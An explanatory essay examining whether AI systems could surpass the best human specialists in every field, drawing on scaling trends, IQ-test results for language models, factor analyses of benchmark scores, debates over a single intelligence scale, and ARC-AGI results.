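Limits on training time, chips and money could slow scaling considerably, but they don't set a level of ability that scaling can't pass. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half the pace of training computation. Leading companies have made up the difference partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI warns that this could stop working within a few years. Training costs are also rising 3.5 times a year, or tenfold in under two years.

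Data may be the tighter constraint on specialist skills. Millidge argued in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) that scaling laws mainly reflect the data a model learns from, and developed the point in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). A model learns common patterns before rare ones, so one trained on ordinary web pages will pick up forum slang and celebrity gossip long before advanced mathematics. Enlarging the model further should still improve its mathematics, but extremely slowly.

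Developers get round this by changing the data. They select the most useful texts, generate artificial examples, and pay people to do difficult tasks and record their reasoning. Millidge thinks better data explains much of why some tiny models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago, though he describes much of the post as a practitioner's intuition. Top specialists' skills are by definition rare, so a system's ability in a field depends heavily on whether anyone has supplied good examples of the work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a score, reduces the need for examples but requires a reliable way to score the results. Fields with small markets, few written records and no clear test of success could therefore lag far behind software and mathematics.

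Skills can also interfere with one another. With a fixed training budget, training on more law means training on less of something else, such as surgery. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes how training on different material in stages can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and how material near the end has a stronger influence on the result. A model can eventually forget as fast as it learns. Over long runs it also loses some of its capacity to learn, which extra parameters seem to delay but not prevent.

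This is the closest machine equivalent to a person's choice between law and surgery, and it supports the argument from IQ. But a person can't get a larger brain or a longer life to ease the trade-off, whereas developers have been increasing the budget fivefold each year.

### The comparison with a child growing up

Grilo compared the broad improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a person growing from age 10 to 20, before they specialise. Taken literally, the comparison implies that general growth should have mostly finished around GPT-4, and that later gains should come field by field, in different systems.

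The general ability of AI models has kept improving. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Other models have improved by 6 points a year. Inputs have also kept growing, whereas a brain stops growing in early adulthood. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in computation from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about three-quarters of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

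The comparison is stronger on where the gains come from. Millidge says that scaling up training on web text has played a relatively small part in AI's dramatic progress, and that developers now rely heavily on chosen data and reinforcement learning. That looks more like an adult going to law school than a child growing. This reliance on chosen data also makes the index less reliable, because developers may choose data that resembles the benchmarks, and a rising score could then overstate how broadly the AI has improved.

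Adults specialise largely because they can't study law, medicine and engineering all at once. An AI can, and every copy of it has all of that training. The comparison with growing up leaves out this reason, so it can't show that machines will specialise too. Whether specialised systems do perform best is a separate, empirical question.

### A machine outside the human range

The shared-factor model, which gave the chance of one person reaching the top 0.1% in eight fields, can also describe an agent outside the human range. If the correlation between fields, r, is 0.3, how high must the shared factor, G, be for an agent to have an even chance of passing the 99.9th percentile in all eight?

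The chance in each field must then be the eighth root of one half, which is 0.917:

1 − Φ((3.09 − √0.3 · G) / √0.7) = 0.917

A standard normal variable exceeds −1.385 with a probability of 0.917, so the fraction in brackets must equal −1.385. This gives G = (3.09 + 1.385 × 0.837) / 0.548, or about 7.8. Only about one person in 230 trillion would be 7.8 standard deviations above average, so we would expect to find one only in a population nearly 30,000 times the world's present one. The human distribution describes where people fall and doesn't limit machines, so the formula allows a machine to have a G of 7.8.

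The answer depends on how strongly the fields are correlated and on the standard used. If the standard is matching the best thousand people in a profession of a million, the threshold in each field rises from 3.09 to 5.16 standard deviations.

| Correlation between fields (r) | G needed to be in the top 0.1% of everyone | G needed to match the best thousand in a profession of a million |
|---|---|---|
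| 0.1 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |

Adding fields raises the required G surprisingly little. With r at 0.3 and the easier threshold, an even chance of passing in all of a hundred fields requires a G of 9.4, compared with 7.8 for eight fields. Once the shared factor is high enough to leave a margin in every field, a low draw in any one of them rarely brings the score there below the threshold.

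This result depends on two strong assumptions, that scaling raises G and that G raises every skill by the same amount. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) casts doubt on the second, since larger models may improve faster in some areas than in others. If one of the eight skills, such as controlling physical systems, did not depend on G at all, the chance of reaching the top 0.1% in that skill would stay at one in a thousand however high G went.

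The model also assumes that a machine's skills scatter around its general level as narrowly as a person's do. If they scattered three times as widely, the required G would rise from 7.8 to 12.0. However, the model treats the field-specific part of skill as random, while developers can see where a system is weak and train it there, which would lower the required G.

Nobody knows how many standard deviations of G a tenfold increase in computation would add. The question may have no answer if people differ in IQ because of mutations and machines differ because of size, since G would then measure two different things.

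## Whether people and machines fit on one scale of intelligence

The calculation that put a machine 7.8 standard deviations above the average person assumed that people and machines can be placed on the same scale, as does most of the debate. The argument from IQ treats a larger AI as a cleverer person, and the usual reply is that AI will reach human level on that scale and then surpass it. If intelligence is not a single quantity, both the argument and the reply have to be restated.

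### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture of a single scale of intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he argued that people usually imagine a scale running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer one, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He put the last two almost side by side, reasoning that their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor genetic details. Bostrom later used a similar diagram in *Superintelligence*.

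If the distance between two minds on the diagram reflects how hard it is to build one after the other, the diagram implies that AI will cross the human range very fast. Engineers might need decades to match the village idiot and very little time after that to match Einstein. Then an AI that could do a specialist's job at all would soon do it better than the best specialist.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Anna Salamon, in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggested that the line could measure either how much design work a mind requires or how much the mind can accomplish. Two people could be close on one scale and far apart on the other. Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the scales would differ so much, partly because what people accomplish depends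 on how they rank against others. If a virus killed enough people with high IQs to lower the whole curve by one standard deviation, he argued, the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in our world.

Even on the scale of design work, the similarity of human brains may not be much of a guide to how fast AI will improve. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Katja Grace, 2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some barely crawl because of a broken part. Repairing one might take an afternoon, but someone who has just built a crawling car from scratch may need two more centuries of engineering to match the fast ones. If people differ in intelligence largely because of harmful mutations, as Millidge suggested, the least able person is like a broken rocket car and an early AI is like the car built from scratch. We could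 not then infer anything about the speed of AI progress from the similarity between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Past cases are better evidence than brain anatomy. AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Grace, has estimated when AI crossed the human range in several of them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at beginner level to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match didn't show that it was the stronger player overall. Grace made a similar estimate in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the group has also studied English draughts (checkers). The last two rows of the table come from a 2020 list by AI Impacts.

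| Task | Range that machines crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

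Chess programs improved at a similar rate within the human range and above it. In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent. Humans range from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. Programs gained about 43 points a year as they rose from 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best one was rated 3,558. The earlier rate is rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a chart that gives no source. The human range covers about three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to the 2020 engine, so a chess version of Yudkowsky's diagram would put the village idiot and Einstein far apart.

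These periods include the decades researchers needed to find a method that worked. Once they have one, a single system can cross the human range much faster. Techyes (2017) reported that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat the best chess program after four hours of training. After eight hours it beat the program that had first defeated the human world champion at Go.

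Language models have crossed parts of the human range in months. In July 2025, less than a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest is for school pupils, so reaching that standard is still a long way from matching the world's best mathematicians. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

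AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that most of the slow cases are board games. Developers also now increase computing power far faster than chess programmers did. The old durations are therefore a poor guide to how long the next crossing of the human range will take, but they show that a machine can take many years to get from the level of an ordinary player to that of a champion.

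### How wide the human range is

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, argues that Yudkowsky's diagram makes the human range much too narrow. It claims that in mathematics, programming, writing and many other activities, a typical practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The median person couldn't have invented general relativity before 1920 and can't contribute usefully to the great open problems in physics.

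One commenter replied that these examples are circular, because problems that only the most able people can solve will separate them from everyone else however narrow the human range is. Another cited 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a natural unit of measurement, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst.

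Much of the difference in skill also comes from training. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read, and now most can. To separate learning ability from training, a commenter found a 1960s study in which monkeys, chimpanzees and people learned to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The commenter concluded that the gap between the best and worst humans is about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys.

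That conclusion depends on measuring the gaps by subtraction. The children needed 710 fewer attempts than the monkeys, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children, so the gaps look about equal. If we divide instead, the children learned 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys and the best humans 5.5 times as fast as the children, so the human range looks much wider. Young children are also a poor stand-in for the least able adults. But even with perfect data, we wouldn't know whether to subtract or divide, and Yudkowsky's diagram has no units to help us decide.

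### What happens when models take IQ tests

IQ scores have a precise meaning, at least for people, and language models now score very highly on IQ tests. Most of their published scores come from TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott. It uses a public test from Mensa Norway, part of a society for people with high IQs. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains the procedure. The test has 35 visual pattern puzzles. Models that accept images see the originals, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may repeat the question up to ten times. In April 2026 the best score was 145, which would put a person in the top 0.13% of the population.

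Answers to a public test may be in a model's training data, so Lott wrote new questions and kept them offline, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 and 116 on the offline one. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the offline test, the first score above 130, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Memorised answers therefore can't explain all of the progress, although a model can still benefit from having seen thousands of similar puzzles.

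In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ", which is 15 points, but added that this was a "vibe" and not scientifically accurate. His estimate was about right for the offline test, where the best score rose by 20 points in the 15 months after o3's result, or 16 a year, though this compares only two models. On the public test the best score rose by nine points in a year, but 145 may be close to the highest score that 35 questions can measure.

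The trend can't continue for long, because an IQ score is a rank among people. In a population of eight billion, the highest-ranking person should be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 195. At 15 points a year, the best model would reach that level around 2030. After that there would be nobody left to rank it against, so a higher IQ would have no clear meaning.

A more serious problem is that an IQ score may not predict a machine's other abilities as it does a person's. Psychologists care about IQ because people who do well on the puzzles tend to do somewhat better at other things. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists TrackingAI's results from April 2026, which don't look like those of any human test-taker. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 when it saw the puzzles as images and 73 when it read them as text. Only about 4% of people score below 73. Claude Opus 4.6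 scored 130 with text and 82 with images. Some of these low scores may come from how TrackingAI presented the questions, but a test can't measure a model's general ability if changing the format moves its score from 145 to 73.

In TechCrunch's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, Mike Cook of King's College London makes a similar objection. He points out that people can raise their IQ scores by practising, and that models have in effect practised a great deal. A person who practised that much would get better at the puzzles without becoming a better doctor or engineer. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment at Apple that shows how narrow a machine's skill can be. When researchers added irrelevant information to simple mathematical word problems, several models did much worse.

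The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* covers a later talk in which Altman argued that language models already surpass human intelligence in some areas but "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think we should expect this unevenness. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they argue against what they call the linear model, on which AI progresses from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. On their view, an agent that can handle a wider range of goals and environments is more generally intelligent.

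An agent can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and badly with others. Giving each agent a single score requires listing the types of task and deciding how much each one counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such choice is arbitrary, and that another equally plausible choice would give a very different ranking. Suppose a machine scores 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 in three fields, and a person scores 5 in each. With equal weights, the machine scores higher, 20 to 15. If the third field counts three times as much, the person scores higher, 25 to 24.

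Even if psychologists have found a single factor behind human abilities, a factor that summarises the differences between people would not automatically apply to a machine with a different design. A single scale could therefore work well for people and fail for a group that includes machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even human intelligence is one thing, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that humans are general at all, but the case against a shared scale doesn't depend on these claims.

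They call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within one field. A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence against a machine's intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at recognising objects, just as optical illusions don't show that people can't see. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence that a machine can do anything else.

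Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds work differently from machines, so an AI better than us at virtually everything is unlikely. This prediction is the part of their case most relevant to the claim about humans, but also the least secure. A machine with a different design will probably make different mistakes, but it won't necessarily do worse overall in any field. AlphaZero plays chess better than grandmasters, although it doesn't learn or think about the game as they do.

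Developers can also fix weaknesses once they know about them. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which succeeded. The post's author replied that models still have very sharp gaps in their abilities, which makes a single scale misleading. Google DeepMind evidently thinks such gaps still matter, because in November 2026 it released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when the wording changes slightly (Levytam, 2026).

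Another commenter defended the scale as a summary of the long-run trend. If AI goes from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years, a single scale will describe the start and the end well enough, and only the period in between will be confusing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably answer that this period may last indefinitely.

### Whether current models already have general intelligence

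In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean strong performance across several areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, or a mind that works like a human one. They argue that no person can do every cognitive task, so an AI shouldn't have to either.

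They sort the evidence into three levels:

1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
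3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and his colleagues think leading models meet the requirements of the first two levels. They also call machine intelligence "alien", so they agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that it needn't resemble ours. The two groups disagree mostly about whether "general intelligence" is a standard that a system can meet, as Chen and his colleagues think, or a matter of degree along many dimensions, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think. The three levels also look rather like a linear scale and could mislead in the same way, since a model can solve olympiad problems and still fail at something any literate adult can do.

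Even if Chen and his colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that AI could surpass the best specialists in every field, because their standard is an ordinary individual.

### Comparing field by field

The claim that AI could surpass the best human specialists in every field doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it compares them one field at a time. If the AI scores higher in every field, it also has the higher total, whatever positive weights we give the fields. The arbitrary choices that trouble Chilson and Schwitzgebel affect the ranking only when the AI scores higher in some fields and humans score higher in others.

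The claim that AI could surpass specialists in "virtually" every field depends on how we divide work into fields. A machine that is worse than people at manual work could lose in one field or in twenty, depending on whether we count surgery, plumbing and carpentry together or separately. A list of existing occupations would be a reasonable way to make the division. The claim is about human specialists, so the fields that people specialise in are the right ones to use, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that human standards are a biased way to define intelligence.

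Each field still needs its own way to decide who is better. In chess, the players can play each other. In law, a system might draft better contracts than any solicitor but be very bad at calming a frightened client, and specialists would have to agree on how much each skill matters before anyone could say it had surpassed them.

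## Whether AI abilities rise together

People who reject the argument from IQ usually reply that general-purpose systems improve at everything at once. Their standard example is GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3, but comparing two models gives only weak evidence for a general rule. Researchers have since tested the claim on hundreds of models, using a version of the method Spearman used on schoolchildren in 1904.

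### Models as pupils, benchmarks as school subjects

The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding and biology, the correlations will all be positive.

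The next step is to see how much of the difference between models one number per model can capture. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most, which statisticians call the first component. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.875, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their standardized scores. It would still explain 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated, and chance pushes that figure higher in small samples. Researchers therefore generate random tables of the same size and count a component as real only if it explains more variance than nearly all of its random counterparts.

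### One large factor in every sample

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with scores for 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, and scores on the different tests were positively correlated, as psychologists find in people.

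Krakauer studied 39 better-known models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Developers had published only 42% of the possible scores, so the main result comes from the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science.

Two analyses from 2026 took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself under uniform conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 configurations of 89 models and 12 benchmarks from July 2026. A configuration is a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Four of its benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step jobs at a computer's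 command line. The pattern extends to creative tasks, on which *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

The methods differ slightly, so small differences between the rows mean little. But every figure is above the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people. Zhu reports an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, whereas Ilić and Gignac put the average between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. So a model that leads on one benchmark is more likely to be near the top on others than a person who leads on one mental test. That weakens the fourth step of the argument from IQ, the assumption that AI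 systems specialise as people do.

However, these samples include only language models, not specialised programs like Stockfish, which plays chess far better than any person but can't attempt the other tasks. The results therefore can't show that one general system will outdo the specialised ones.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Because of this agreement, it rates models with a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can also be used to compare models released years apart, which have often been tested on different benchmarks because the older benchmarks had saturated.

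The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88%. Fitting the curves to all the published results at once gives an estimate of C for every model. The unit is arbitrary, like a point of IQ, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

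A single number fits this data less well than the table might suggest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured only about half of the variation in the scores behind the index. That analysis used a wider mix of benchmarks, including video, computer-aided design and games, and had to estimate many missing scores. Both the variety and the estimates could lower the share. If variety is the main reason, the higher figures elsewhere partly reflect how similar their benchmarks are.

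### Other reasons for scores to move together

The most obvious reason scores on unrelated skills can correlate is that newer models do better on both. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models of the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If older models average 20 on both tests and newer ones average 80, pooling equal numbers of old and new models gives a correlation of 0.97. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

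Krakauer corrected for time by fitting a trend to each benchmark and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. Zhu made a similar correction using a different measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² of 0.505), and removing its effect lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The correction may also remove too much, because newer models really are better.

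Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results on 19 reasoning tasks and found that the dominant factor largely tracked the number of parameters. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. This makes it harder to interpret the factor as a hidden ability like *g*, but is much less of a problem for the reply to the argument from IQ, which is that larger systems are better at everything.

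A cleaner test of that reply would vary only a model's size. Google did roughly this with its PaLM 2 models, according to Ilić and Gignac, testing versions with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not at a steady rate on every test. The largest version was only about four times the size of the smallest, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger increases between generations.

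Two further causes are harder to remove. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which contain material relevant to nearly every test. A model that has learned more from this text will do better on both law and chemistry, even if the two abilities share nothing inside the model. This resembles Thomson's explanation of human test scores, in which tests correlate because they sample some of the same small processes. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and a company that works on all of them will raise its model's scores on all of them. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 included a table of nineteen such benchmarks.

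### Whether models are starting to specialise

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already peaked. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most laboratories were just training larger models. The share fell to 80% for models released in the next six months and to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories pursuing different designs and to models using tools, such as programs that run code, for parts of their work.

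The 64% rests on four models, too few for any statistical test, as Krakauer acknowledges. A five-benchmark version with seven models in each of the earlier two periods shows a fall from 92% to 77%, which is better but still weak evidence. Saturation could also explain some of the decline. Once the best models score near the maximum on school arithmetic, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and badly written questions, and luck on one test doesn't predict luck on another. Range restriction makes IQ look less useful among a company's staff in much the same way.

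Krakauer also subtracted the first component from every score. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer reads this as a trade-off in which gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and low ones must offset a high one. If the remainders vary by the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to the observed −0.24. The subtraction doesn't determine which benchmarks go together, though. Competition mathematics went with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there may be two loose families of skill.

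Zhu's larger and more recent sample does not show the general factor splitting into several. Only the first component was larger than chance would produce, and the four benchmarks of paid work did not form a separate factor. Zhu also predicted each of those four from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for slightly more, 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, the average did better than the three factors, but those methods fitted the data worse.

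The number of factors found depends partly on the method. Zhu lists one analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight. Kearns found one dominant factor with a standard analysis, but two large factors of similar size when the analysis allowed scores to flatten out near the top and bottom of each test. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on evaluating AI, attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities, but nobody has assembled a comparable set for AI.

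The clearest sign of specialisation is the second component in Epoch AI's data. Models that score highly on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding. It suggests that a company's priorities influence what its models do best, which is a mild form of the specialisation that the argument from IQ predicts.

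### What correlations leave out

None of these results compares models with people. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a law test and 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 on a medical test. The correlation between the tests is 1, but if the best lawyers and doctors score 95, every model is far below them. If every model scored 45 points higher on both tests, the best model would match the lawyers and beat the doctors, and the correlation would not change.

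A correlation also doesn't measure how fast each skill improves. If the medical scores had been 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19, their correlation with the law scores would again be 1, but the models would take much longer to catch up with doctors than with lawyers. Real benchmark scores also improve at different rates. In Krakauer's data, the trend was 9 percentage points a year on general knowledge and 34 on competition mathematics, partly because the models were already closer to the maximum score on general knowledge. So abilities can rise together and still reach the level of the best specialists many years apart.

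AI models may also differ from people in which tasks they find difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: visual pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern of difficulty similar to that of the human volunteers. The other eight showed no resemblance or did relatively better where people struggled. In the token search, people mostly had trouble remembering where they had looked. Several models did badly even with a complete record of their moves, especially when the boxes were shown as an image. The comparison is rough because there were only 11 volunteers.

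### General ability or separate practice

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

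Early language models, which developers trained to predict ordinary web text, outperformed systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks. This suggests that general training can improve many abilities at once. But Anthropic's investment in coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that developers have to work on some abilities separately. Developers are also spending heavily on practice material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvement were enough.

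Whether AI needs separate investment in each field affects the cost of surpassing specialists more than whether it can happen. In a contingent world, where it does, progress would continue only as long as the funding. A developer could still pay for work in every field and put the results in one model.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known case for separate practice in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was trying to explain why models did so well on tests yet made basic mistakes in ordinary use, such as fixing one bug in a program by bringing back an earlier one. He imagined two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every standard technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second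 student to have the better career, because that student seems to have a talent that goes beyond the contests.

Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that researchers draw on the benchmarks when they design practice tasks. If so, a model's scores would overstate how well it handles work it wasn't trained on.

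The comparison has an important limit, because a developer can give one model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in each of programming, contract law and radiology. If Sutskever is right, the model would still lack the ability to cope with whatever the practice left out.

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, had drawn a similar distinction in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent. Developers can therefore reach a high score by using enough training data, without the system becoming any better at learning something new.

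To surpass the best specialists, an AI needs skill, not intelligence in Chollet's sense. A patient has no reason to care how many scans a system needed to become the best radiologist. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop looking for a hidden quantity of intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as average performance across a range of tasks. But a good average would not show that an AI surpasses specialists in every field, because the system could still be terrible in one of them.

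Intelligence in Chollet's sense matters most where there is little material to practice on. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no worked solution to train on, and a new disease has no case histories. Top specialists earn their reputations largely on such problems. If AI systems rely on practicing each skill separately, they may match specialists on established work well before they match them on new problems. If they instead learn new things efficiently, the delay could be short.

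### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a series of tests, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of learning. The first, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each shows a few examples of a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive worlds, all of which people can solve. The worlds come without instructions, so a system must discover both the rules and the goal by trying things.

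An AI's skill at one kind of puzzle can carry over poorly to another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The foundation's March 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and that no other leading model reached 1%.

The gap then closed quickly. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In September 2026, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

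The higher figure, 99.9%, is misleading as a comparison between models because the software supplied part of the improvement, as The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026). It may be the fairer measure of what people can get the whole system to do. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. It matters more whether the same software helps with other long tasks or mainly with this one.

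Neither score shows why Astra did so well. Its general ability to learn may have improved, or developers may have built similar games for it to practise on after seeing what the test was like. By Chollet's definition, we can't distinguish these explanations without knowing how much relevant practice the model had. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Since ordinary people can solve all of these worlds, even a perfect score would not show that a system had surpassed a specialist at anything.

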